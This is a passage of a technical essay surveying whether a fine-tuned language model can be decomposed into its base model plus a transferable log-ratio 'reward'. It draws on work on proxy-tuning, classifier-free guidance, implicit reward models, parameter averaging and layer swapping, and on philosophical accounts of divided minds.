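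We also can't use an implicit reward to show that a model is bad at pursuing it. The average log-ratio is never negative over the tuned model's own answers, where it equals the KL divergence from the base, and never positive over the base model's answers. Any tuned model, including the noisy one, therefore scores at least as high as its base on its own implicit reward.

### One model under two prompts

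The same arithmetic works with no second model at all. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, borrowed a technique from image generators. They ran one language model twice, with and without the user's prompt, and scored each next token t by

log P(t | text) + γ · ( log P(t | prompt, text) − log P(t | text) )

This is the rule for decoding-time realignment, with the unprompted run as the base model, the prompted run as the tuned model and γ as the mixing weight. By Bayes' rule, the log-ratio of a whole text measures how much more probable the prompt becomes given the text. A γ above 1 therefore favors text that makes the prompt easier to guess.

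Sanchez and colleagues tested a weight of 1.5 on 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. All 15 improved on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6 to 81.3 percent, above the 77.9 percent scored by PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, all 15 got slightly worse. On arithmetic problems with written reasoning, small increases in the weight raised accuracy. Large increases still produced answers in a valid format, but the reasoning got worse and accuracy fell.

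Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, generalize this to sums of any number of models and prompts. One of their formulas doubles the model's log probabilities under a prompt asking for formal language and subtracts its log probabilities without that prompt, which is a mixing weight of 2. When asked about pandas, the model with only the formal prompt began "Certainly! Pandas are fascinating creatures". The combination began "Certainly, user" and went on to give the animal's Latin name. In a larger test with 1,000 tasks, traits such as formality and simplicity mostly increased nearly linearly with their share of the total weight.

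Subtracting a prompt can also suppress a trait. Dekoninck and colleagues had models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. Subtracting 0.6 times the log probabilities under a prompt for toxicity lowered Llama-2-13B's average toxicity score from 0.288 to 0.208. With Pythia-12B, the subtraction also made the text less natural, raising its perplexity under that model from 22.9 to 32.4. Applying the subtraction only to tokens that the toxic prompt had made more likely avoided this increase and reduced toxicity slightly further.

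High weights need the same safeguard here as in contrastive decoding. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applies classifier-free guidance to system prompts and excludes tokens that have low probability under the prompted model, even if the prompt greatly raised their probability. According to the paper, this rule departs from the probabilistic interpretation but works well in practice.

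Dekoninck and colleagues also prove that their combinations are optimal. For any list of distributions Q_i with weights λ_i, under mild conditions, the distribution P that minimizes

Σ_i λ_i · KL(P ‖ Q_i)

is the softmax of the weighted sum of log probabilities, divided by the total weight. Proxy-tuning fits this too, with weights of 1 for the large base, 1 for the expert and −1 for the anti-expert. But the theorem places no condition on where the distributions come from. An objective of this kind comes free with the arithmetic, so being optimal for one says nothing about how a model was trained.

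These results weaken one part of the case that the difference is a detachable reward. A log-ratio that no training produced can also strengthen a behavior smoothly and break down at high weights. One could call "be formal" a reward expressed in words, but then any text that shifts a model's predictions would count as a reward, and saying that fine-tuning adds one would explain very little.

### What a single token's log-ratio measures

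Even when training used a reward, the log-ratios of single tokens don't identify it. For example, one rule might give two points at the end of a correct answer. A second rule might do the same, but also give one point for opening with "First" and take it back at the end. Every finished answer has the same total under both rules, so both have the same optimal model.

In general, Rafailov and colleagues count two token-level rewards r and r′ as equivalent if, at every token,

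r′ = r + Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before it)

where Φ can be any function of the text so far. Over an answer the Φ terms cancel except at the start and the end. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal model, as an older theorem establishes, and Rafailov and colleagues show that they also predict the same human choices between answers. Neither the model nor the preference data can therefore reveal which of them people had in mind.

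The log-ratio picks out one member of each such family, the optimal advantage. An advantage is how much choosing a token changes the expected reward, so the log-ratio can help locate mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8B model on comparisons of whole summaries, then altered a summary of a post about a job interview, changing a $38,000 offer to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratio identified the altered words and stayed about the same for most of the others, although the training data never marked individual errors. This is one illustrative example, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

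*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a weakness in a related use of implicit rewards. Developers sometimes train one to predict only whether a finished answer is correct, then use its running total to judge unfinished answers. The training never fitted those partial totals to any target.

Advantages also depend on the model that will write the rest of the answer, which matters when we apply them to a different model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can either work a problem out or guess, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 2β and a wrong one earns nothing. The small and large base models each start by working the problem out half the time and by guessing the other half, but the large one is much better at working problems out.

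| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model correct after working it out | 10% | 90% |
| Base model correct after guessing | 30% | 30% |
| Works it out after ideal training | 36% | 70% |
| Works it out with the small pair's log-ratio added at each token | | 36% |

Training teaches the small model to guess more often, which is right for a model that is bad at working problems out. Up-scaling makes the large model guess more often too, which is wrong for that model, even though the reward is the same for both. If one could rescale once over whole answers, the large model would work problems out 70 percent of the time, as it should, because the ratio for a whole answer depends only on the reward.

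Rafailov and colleagues conclude that emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning both steer the large model by the small model's advantages. So although a whole-answer reward can in theory be detached exactly, what these methods transfer also depends on how well the small model itself is likely to complete the answer. The error should be small when both models are good and bad at the same things, which may partly explain why pairs closer in size transferred better.

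### Predictions that could have failed

Defenders of the reward reading can answer the any-two-models objection well. A reward trivially exists for any two models, but nothing guarantees that the same reward will work on a third. The noisy model's log-ratio, for example, would presumably not help a larger base model. The factorization also doesn't guarantee that scaling a log-ratio will imitate a new training run. Researchers have tested several predictions of this kind.

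| Prediction | How well it held |
|---|---|
| Added to a larger base, the log-ratio reproduces direct tuning | Partly. In RAST it closed 27 to 85 percent of the gap, depending on the sizes |
| Multiplied by λ, it reproduces training at a penalty of β/λ | Win rates agreed well, but the models' rankings of answers diverged at high weights |
| Training changes small and large models in the same direction | More similar changes went with better transfer, among only four model sizes |
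| It can train another model in place of a reward | It improved a 7B model, but was less reliable late in long solutions |

Some transfers failed outright, such as proxy-tuning with a 1.1B expert on TruthfulQA, so the predictions could have failed. On the whole, they did better than we would expect from an arbitrary difference between two models.

These results support the claim that the difference can be transferred between models, but not that it is specifically a reward. Log-ratios also transferred when training involved no reward, as with the code and news experts in proxy-tuning. In those cases, the difference between two small models was a fairly good estimate of how a larger model should change. A style or a set of facts would be equally transferable.

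A reward for helpful answers, unlike a style, should still favor the same content when it is worded differently. One can test whether the log-ratio does this by using it to score answers instead of to generate them.

### Ranking answers

Razin and colleagues compared two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small component that computes a score from the network's internal representation of a finished answer. An implicit reward model uses β times the log-ratio as the score. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same preference data and loss. They then measured how often each kind gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

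In the simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and marked the agreeing ones as preferred. Both the explicit and implicit judges learned to rank these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. The explicit judges still scored 100 percent on paraphrases of the answers, but the implicit judges scored about 2 percent.

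A score of 2 percent is far worse than guessing and means the implicit judges almost always ranked the wrong answer higher. Razin and colleagues explain this by how training changes the probabilities. Raising the probability of the tokens in a preferred answer can lower the probability of other tokens that would fit in the same places, which are the tokens a paraphrase is likely to use. Lowering the probability of the tokens in a rejected answer can likewise raise the probability of their alternatives. An explicit judge largely avoids this because it scores answers from internal representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit judge's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at exactly 50 percent.

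Besides the extreme training set of eight handwritten answers, the researchers trained judges on two ordinary datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
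| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set, with answers in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

When the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, the implicit judges did worse than the explicit ones, narrowly in chat and by 47 points in mathematics. When the subject changed, the implicit judges did as well or better. The evidence that they did better comes from the judges trained on chat, since all those trained on mathematics scored close to chance on other subjects. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit judges sometimes do better on a new subject.

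Earlier work, including *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), had reported the general weakness. Razin and colleagues found evidence against a commonly suspected explanation, that an implicit judge has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. A 1B model trained as an implicit judge told correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks with an accuracy of 0.993, slightly above the explicit judge's 0.980, even though it never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

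This is consistent because the log-ratio measures how much training changed a route's probability. If the base model gives a correct route a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and training raises this to 10⁻¹⁸, the log-ratio is 4.6. That is enough to rank the route above one whose probability training did not change, but in practice the model will still never write it. A log-ratio can therefore contain a preference that the tuned model is unable to act on. Adding this log-ratio to a larger model that sometimes finds correct routes would cleanly test whether it can be detached, although steering token by token would help only if the log-ratio already favored the right points early in the route.

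Poor ranking under paraphrase is good evidence that the log-ratio depends heavily on surface form, but it doesn't predict that steering will fail. When the log-ratio is used to rank, it has to compare finished answers from other writers, whatever their wording. In up-scaling, it only adjusts a large model's next-token probabilities, and the large model already gives nonsense a low probability. A preference for particular wording does less harm there, because the large model can adopt that wording, as the proxy-tuned models adopted the expert's hash signs.

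### Portable Reward Tuning

If the difference is supposed to move between models, one could train it for that purpose from the start. Portable Reward Tuning, the method of Chijiwa and colleagues, does this by leaving the base model untouched and training a second network to output a number r(t) for every token t in the vocabulary. The combined model's next-token probabilities are

softmax( log p(t) + r(t) )

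where p is the base model. The second network starts as a copy of the base. Training uses ordinary examples and the ordinary next-token loss, but applies the loss to the combined probabilities and updates only the second network. This raises r for the token that actually comes next, relative to the tokens that the base model expected. Afterwards, one can replace p with any model that has the same vocabulary.

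The result is an explicit reward, but not in Razin and colleagues' sense. It is never trained on ratings or comparisons, and it scores possible next tokens instead of finished answers. Because of the one-to-one correspondence, it can represent exactly the changes that fine-tuning can. Subtracting the base model's log probabilities from the combined model's recovers r, up to a constant. There is no obvious reason for it to be less sensitive to wording than a log-ratio.

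Chijiwa and colleagues compared Portable Reward Tuning with emulated fine-tuning on arithmetic problems and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, using Llama, Qwen and Falcon models. They also classified photographs of cars, birds and flowers. Some tests moved the reward to a larger model, and others moved it to a model with newer pretraining data, such as from Qwen2 0.5B to the Qwen2.5 models. Overall the two methods were about equally accurate, so training the difference as a separate object evidently didn't make it transfer any better, but Portable Reward Tuning was faster.

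In one example from Chijiwa and colleagues, a problem says that James has 6 more candies than Robert, who turns out to have 27. When the solution reaches James's total, Llama 3 8B alone would write just "33". With a reward trained on Llama 3.2 1B, it writes "6 + 27 = 33" and goes on to the correct final answer. Without the reward from the start, the 8B base model answered only "18", which is wrong. The reward added a habit of showing each step to a model that could already do the sums.

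The paper also proves a bound on how much the combined model changes when the base model is replaced. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most ε, and the reward doesn't favor any token too extremely, the divergence between the two combined models is at most proportional to √ε. This is reassuring for a minor update, but of little use for a move to a much larger or better model, which is when people most want to reuse a reward.

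Another experiment distinguishes how well the reward classifies by itself from how well it guides a base model. Chijiwa and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushed the reward toward giving all options similar scores. As they strengthened this term, the reward by itself became worse at classifying flowers, but its combination with a base model did not get worse, and it improved on some photographs and arithmetic problems.

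## Whether the base model survives intact after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally overwrites the base model's parameters. Decoding-time methods can still use the base model because they load a saved copy of it alongside the tuned model. Their success therefore doesn't show that the base model survives inside the tuned one with some preferences added. These methods combine the two models' output probabilities, so the result would be the same if the tuned model were an entirely different network that gave the same probabilities.

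### Three meanings of "intact"

"Intact" could mean that one can recover the base model's output preferences by subtraction. Subtracting the log-ratio from the tuned model's log probabilities gives the base model's log probabilities, but only because the log-ratio was calculated using them.

Subtraction is more informative when the log-ratio comes from somewhere else. Suppose a developer has lost a large base model and estimates it by subtracting a small pair's log-ratio from the large tuned model:

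log q_L(t) − [ log q_S(t) − log p_S(t) ]

Subtracting the small pair's tuned-to-base log-ratio from the large tuned model's log probabilities estimates the large base model. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the error for each token is equal in size and opposite in sign to up-scaling's error in estimating the large tuned model. Its size is the difference between the two pairs' log-ratios. Up-scaling's partial success therefore suggests that one could partly recover a base model's preferences without having the base model, although the same error can matter more in one model than in the other.

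A stronger claim is that the base model's abilities remain in the tuned model's parameters, so the tuned model could still do whatever the base model could, given the right prompt or enough attempts. Another claim is that the base model's computations remain, so each layer still does the same work on the same internal states and fine-tuning only added something afterwards. These claims differ because a model could keep an ability but carry it out through different computations, or keep a computation whose result no longer affects its answers.

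### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known argument that fine-tuning adds little is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early evidence. Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a good assistant with 1,000 examples, and Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues got one to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt, without further training.

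The hypothesis is about where abilities come from, not whether they survive. Fine-tuning could add almost nothing and still destroy a good deal.

Critics soon questioned the superficial alignment hypothesis even as an account of where a model's abilities come from. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. Scores in mathematics, coding and instruction following kept rising as a power of the number of examples, whereas learning a format should take only a few. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested what retraining only the last step of the network, which turns internal states into logits, can achieve. This was enough to make the answers safe and free of toxic language, but it left a gap in arithmetic and on TruthfulQA.

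Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the two sides talked past each other because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They propose measuring how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task, if it can use the model's weights for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the required score, θ the model's weights and P the program. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra parameters, all of which count toward its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported their lengths as upper limits.

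On GSM8K, three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. A program that small can't contain much arithmetic, which is good evidence that the ability came from pretraining.

The results for a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, are more mixed. Before post-training, its best GSM8K score was 58.4 percent, and reaching it took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, the best score was 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped. Post-training made existing performance much easier to reach, but it also added 24 points that none of the tested programs could get from the pretrained model. Some of this gain may come from GSM8K's training problems, which the developers included in post-training.

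Their definition also leaves open how short a program must be, and how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial, so the claim that adaptation is superficial is hard to refute. The definition is more useful for measuring how long a program each task needs than for deciding whether that claim is true or false.

### Abilities gained and lost

Another way to look for hidden abilities is to give a model many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B Qwen model, always picking the most likely token, solved only after reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. The paper still found that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger effect on formatting.

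The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying it directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved within 32. When the model was first fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The paper suggests that the demonstrations had already shown the model the solutions.

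*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of the reasoning a base model can produce. A model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, especially when it gets 64 attempts at a school arithmetic problem.

Making a base model's likely answers more likely, as power sampling does, is not always enough to match reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling on Qwen3-4B. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6 percent, no better than ordinary sampling at 10.0, and the reinforcement-trained model scored 23.1. Power sampling also left more answers unfinished on AIME, so the sampler may explain part of its failure.

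All these tests measure what the base model could already do. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined what the tuned model can still do by sorting problems according to which model solved them at least once. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem for the first three pairs below and 256 for the last.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Both solved | Only the tuned model | Only the base | Neither |
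|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL still solved 93 percent of the problems its base model solved, and Phi-4 still solved 99 percent. Two identical models would differ on some problems by chance, but their gains and losses should be about equal. ProRL lost 175 problems and gained 48, so chance doesn't explain the difference. ProRL's base, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was already a tuned model, so this comparison shows only what survived the later reinforcement learning.

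Abilities can remain in a tuned model's own parameters after they have almost disappeared from its answers. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) provides direct evidence of this by distinguishing failing to start a valid solution from starting one and failing to complete it. The paper used arithmetic problems with several families of solutions, some of which became rare during reinforcement learning. One trained model produced a chosen family in 1.8 percent of its free attempts. When the researchers supplied just enough of the opening to enter that family, the model completed the solution 21.2 percent of the time, about as often as when they supplied the whole first calculation. Training had mostly lowered the probability of the first number in the solution.

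### Answers the base model almost never gives

Reweighting can't raise a probability of exactly zero. Softmax never outputs zero, but software that samples from only the most likely tokens sets the probability of all others to zero. Tuning can also add tokens that the base model lacks. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to an Nvidia model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. The original model can't produce these tokens, so they have no log-ratio. It can still spell the same words with its old tokens, so one could compare the two models byte by byte.

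For reinforcement learning, very small probabilities are nearly as limiting as zero. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 8,192 attempts have less than a 1 percent chance of including a correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when no attempt is correct. The problems that most need new reasoning therefore contribute nothing to training, and the paper proposes a curriculum as a remedy.

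Fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids this limit because it raises the probability of whatever the examples contain, even if the model would never have written it. Wu and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, using the same 7B Qwen mathematics model and dataset for both. With 256 attempts per problem, the model tuned on demonstrations solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the reinforcement-trained model solved fewer than the base on four. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, the reinforcement-trained model solved 40.8 percent with one attempt, compared with 36.0 percent for the model tuned on demonstrations. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement-trained model solved 55.2 percent and the model tuned on demonstrations solved 66.9 percent.

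The ratios can become enormous when tuning adds knowledge. Suppose a small base model gives the name of a newly elected president a probability of one in a million, and its tuned version gives it 0.9. The ratio for the name is 900,000, and the ratio for everything else is about 0.1. If a large base model also gives the name one in a million, up-scaling raises it to 0.9. If the large model gives it one in a hundred million, up-scaling raises it to only 8 percent. Neither base model knows who won, so the difference between these two tiny probabilities means nothing, yet it determines whether the fact transfers. (The news questions for GPT-3.5 avoided this problem because the answers were single letters.)

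Raghavendra and colleagues found that suitable post-training greatly improved models' ability to take in new facts and use them in multi-step questions. One can still write the resulting model as the base model times a ratio, but the new knowledge is in the ratio. The factorization therefore doesn't show that a tuned model's knowledge came from pretraining.

### Averaging parameters instead of mixing logits

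Instead of mixing the two models' logits, as in decoding-time realignment, developers can average their parameters with the same weights. With θ for a model's full list of parameters, the rule is

θ_λ = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_tuned

Combining the models' parameters instead of their logits produces one new network, which works only if the two sets of parameters are compatible. The two methods would give the same result if logits changed in proportion to parameters. This is nearly true for very small parameter changes, but large networks are far from linear over larger ones.

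When Liu and colleagues compared averaging parameters with mixing logits on Zephyr 7B, averaging did worse. This result supports only the claim about output preferences. Logit mixing runs the base model, so it uses that model's exact preferences. Averaging has to recover them from a blended network, which works less well. The comparison doesn't test whether Zephyr itself kept the base model's abilities.

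Their appendix does show a large loss in one ability. Preference tuning lowered Zephyr's GSM8K score from 36.5 to 12.7 percent, and retraining with twice the KL penalty gave 30.0 percent. Because the retraining started from the base model, this result shows that a stronger penalty preserves more arithmetic ability, but not whether the original Zephyr could still solve the problems it had begun to fail if given a better prompt.

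In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) averaged the parameters of specialist models with those of their bases, which were already instruction-tuned. One specialist, a version of Qwen3.5 9B, was trained to classify customer calls by outcome. The scores below are accuracy for call outcomes and word overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks.

| Specialist's share of the average | Call outcome | Listing follow-up tasks | Meeting summaries |
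|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 49.8 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| 0.2 | 77.8 | 46.7 | 53.8 |
| 1 (specialist) | 84.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

When the specialist made up 20 percent of the average, the combined model had most of the specialist's skill and nearly all of the base's other abilities. This doesn't show that the specialist had kept those abilities, because they could have come from the base, which made up the other 80 percent. The specialist's training had taught it to reply with only a category name, so it would score close to zero on summarization even if it could still write a summary.

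The result gives some support to the claim about computations. If fine-tuning had thoroughly reorganized the network, a blend of old and new parameters should work badly. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped near the midpoint between image classifiers trained from separate starting points, even after their neurons were matched, though it also reports that parameter and logit mixing complement each other. Averaging was less successful with small models. At equal shares, across four customer-service tasks, a 0.6B specialist lost 9.6 points on its own task and gained only 2.0 on the others, while the 9B specialists gained on both.

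Raj and colleagues tried averaging on a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a language model judging its answers. This training lowered its scores by 24 to 38 points on tasks that require copying a short answer from a passage. Averaging its parameters equally with those of the model it was trained from, which had itself been tuned, recovered 41 percent of the loss. Moving the parameters further in the direction of training, as with a λ above 1, increased the loss by 36 percent.

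The answers themselves better support the claim that the model kept its abilities. The correct words appeared in the judge-trained model's answers about as often as before, but the model now put them in full sentences, which lowered the score. So much of what averaging restored was probably a habit of answering briefly. In translation into English, however, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 percent, and the model often copied the source text instead. But training the model to match its parent's next-token probabilities returned translation to about its old level, even though the training prompts contained no translation.

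### Swapping layers between the two models

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the base model's computations remain. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on questions such as whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which is zero when they separate the two kinds of text no better than chance and negative when they rank them the wrong way round. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to test whether those states contained the relevant information.

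Probes trained on the base model's states for the text itself worked almost as well on the tuned model, losing at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth. At the position where the model forms its answer, probes lost between 0.7 and 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. The tuned models apparently represented the text much as their bases did but used that information differently. However, for two of the three sets of texts, many probes scored so close to perfect that they couldn't have detected small changes.

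A model and its base have the same architecture, so Laubrock could also run the lower layers of one beneath the upper layers of the other. The hybrids wrote fluent text, which shows that each model's layers could still work with the other's internal states. If fine-tuning had only added preferences at the end, the upper layers should have determined how well a hybrid judged authorship. The results for Apertus 1.5 8B on textbook summaries were:

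| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Tuned on demonstrations | Tuned on demonstrations | −0.04 |
| Base | Tuned on demonstrations | 0.59 |
| Tuned on demonstrations | Base | −0.50 |

The difference came from the lower layers. OLMo 2 7B showed a similar pattern on the same texts. Both Apertus hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models, so combining layers itself has effects. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that the tuned model is an unchanged base with something added at the end.

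Fine-tuning can also give a model access to information that its base represents but doesn't use. In the Apertus base model, a probe perfectly separated true negated statements from false ones, but when Laubrock asked the model whether the statements were true, its answers had a d′ of −0.88. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, its answers were perfect too. Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 with 2,000 correctly labeled news texts among its examples. Its d′ for newspaper articles was 2.18, compared with about zero when those texts were left out. Probes of the text that were trained on the base model still worked almost as well as before.

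For negated statements, though, tuning OLMo 2 on demonstrations changed the representation itself. Laubrock copied the tuned model's internal states for the statement into the base model at layer 12, changing nothing else. This transferred 82 percent of the improvement, and it worked nearly as well when the statement came before the question. The base model's upper layers could already use a good representation of a negated statement, but its lower layers had not produced one.

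## Whether separable components are competing drives

A tuned model could have two drives even if no part of its network matches the base model. Hunger and fear are opposed drives in an animal that sees food and smells a predator. The base model and the log-ratio might be opposed drives in the same way, or they might only be two terms in a sum.

### The argument from opposed terms

With a mixing weight of λ, each token t gets the score

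log p(t) + λ · [ log q(t) − log p(t) ]

In the earlier example, the base model complies with a dangerous request nine times in ten and the tuned model refuses it nine times in ten. The log-ratio multiplies the odds of refusing by 81. At a weight of 0.5, the two terms balance and the software complies half the time. One term favors complying and the other favors refusing, each has an adjustable strength, and the output is a compromise. An animal's behavior shifts in much the same way when it gets hungrier or less afraid.

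The same numbers could describe a preference about spelling. If the base model writes "color" nine times in ten and the tuned model writes "colour" nine times in ten, the two terms also oppose each other and balance at 0.5, but few people would call that a conflict of drives. The argument needs a further condition to distinguish motives from other opposed tendencies, as did the arguments of philosophers who inferred parts of the mind from inner conflict.

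### Plato and Davidson on dividing a mind

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato argues that the soul has parts because it can be in conflict. The same thing can't do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. Yet a thirsty person sometimes refuses to drink. Something in that person pulls toward the drink and something pulls away, so these must be two different things, which Plato identifies as appetite and reason.

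Two components that favor different tokens are not opposed in Plato's sense, since a single distribution can give each token a probability of 0.5. They are opposed if one pulls toward a token and the other pulls away from it, which happens in the sum wherever the base model makes a token likely and the log-ratio is negative. But Plato's argument then proves only that software running two models has two parts, since the tuned model by itself gives the token a single score.

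Plato's argument also requires the two sources to differ in kind. Otherwise it would imply that anyone torn between tea and coffee has two appetites in separate parts of the soul. In the *Republic*, reason works out what is good for the whole person, while thirst is simply a desire for drink, and this difference holds across many situations. The log-ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base has no such consistent character, since it can contain a refusal, a format, a news item or a fictional baking researcher.

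Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), which includes the 1982 essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality", sets a different condition. One of its examples, adapted from Freud, is a man who trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he realizes that the branch may stick out and hurt someone, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. Suppose he had judged that removing the danger was not worth the time and trouble, but went back anyway.

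According to Davidson, the conflict between the man's two desires doesn't require a divided mind. Each desire gives him a reason, and he can weigh them against each other only if both are in the same part of his mind. The puzzle is why he then ignores his principle of doing what he thinks best, all things considered. His desire to move the branch gives him a reason to go back, which he considers and finds too weak. The desire also causes him to set the principle aside, though it isn't a reason against the principle.

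When two people are involved, one person's mental state can cause another's without being a reason for it. If someone grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbor into the garden, the gardener's wish causes the visit, but the neighbor's reason for coming is to see the flower. Davidson suggests that something similar happens within one mind when it has partly independent divisions. He places the boundary between them where one state causes another without being a reason for it. Each division also needs its own supporting structure of beliefs, expectations and desires, although the divisions can overlap and need not be little agents.

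Some philosophers think even this case needs no division. *Problems of Rationality* leaves room for a simpler account of a person who doesn't hold the principle, in which the desire to do what seemed best was just weaker than the other desire. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* says that John Heil extends this account to weakness of will generally, but rejects his objection. A desire can be stronger than its rank in a person's judgment about what to do would suggest.

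On Davidson's account, adding a base model's scores to a log-ratio looks like ordinary weighing. Both terms are on the same scale, and the software applies softmax to their sum before picking a token. A case for division would require, for example, a model that reaches an overall verdict against an action and then takes it because of a process that bypassed that verdict. The log-ratio also lacks a supporting structure, since it raises and lowers tokens' scores but has no expectations of its own about what would follow from them.

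### Testing for separate parts

Psychologists have tried to identify the parts of a mental process by experiment, without first deciding whether those parts are motives. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two parts of a process as modules if each can change without the other. Showing this takes two experimental factors, one that affects the first part but not the second and one that does the reverse. All four findings matter, because a measurement that one factor leaves unchanged may just be insensitive unless the other factor changes it.

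Software that adds a log-ratio to a base model seems to pass Sternberg's test easily. Changing λ from 1 to 2 doubles the log-ratio's contribution to every score without changing the base model's contribution. Replacing the base model changes its own contribution but not the log-ratio's. However, Sternberg requires factors that change how a part works without adding, deleting or replacing a part, so replacing the base model doesn't qualify. In any case, the result would apply to a program that someone built from two models, so its parts were already known.

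A tuned model running alone produces only one set of scores, and any parts it has contribute to them jointly. Sternberg calls this a composite measure. To identify the parts from such a measure, a researcher must also know or test how their contributions combine. If the contributions of two parts add up, a factor that changes only one part should have the same effect at every level of a factor that changes only the other.

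Up-scaling turns out to be a test of this kind. Its two factors are the size of the base model and whether it has been through fine-tuning. In the Paris example, the odds of an answer over another question were:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.5 | 2 |
| Large model | 1 | 4, if the log effects add |

If tuning the large model directly gave odds of 4, size and fine-tuning would have additive effects on the log odds. Odds of 10 would mean they interact. Experiments suggest a good deal of interaction, since up-scaling usually closed only part of the gap to direct training. Sternberg also points out that one module should not affect how another works, except by supplying it with data. But the effect of fine-tuning does depend on the base model. Training teaches a model to guess or to work a problem out, whichever it does better, so a different base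 would have led to a different log-ratio.

Even perfect additivity would only describe how the models were made. Soil and sunlight may have additive effects on a plant's height, but the plant doesn't contain a soil part and a sunlight part. Similarly, the factors in up-scaling are events in the history of four networks. To find parts within one network, researchers need factors they can vary while it runs.

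Modules can work together instead of competing. In one of Sternberg's examples, an animal detects a signal through one process and decides how to respond through another, and each process can be modified separately.

### Double dissociations without modules

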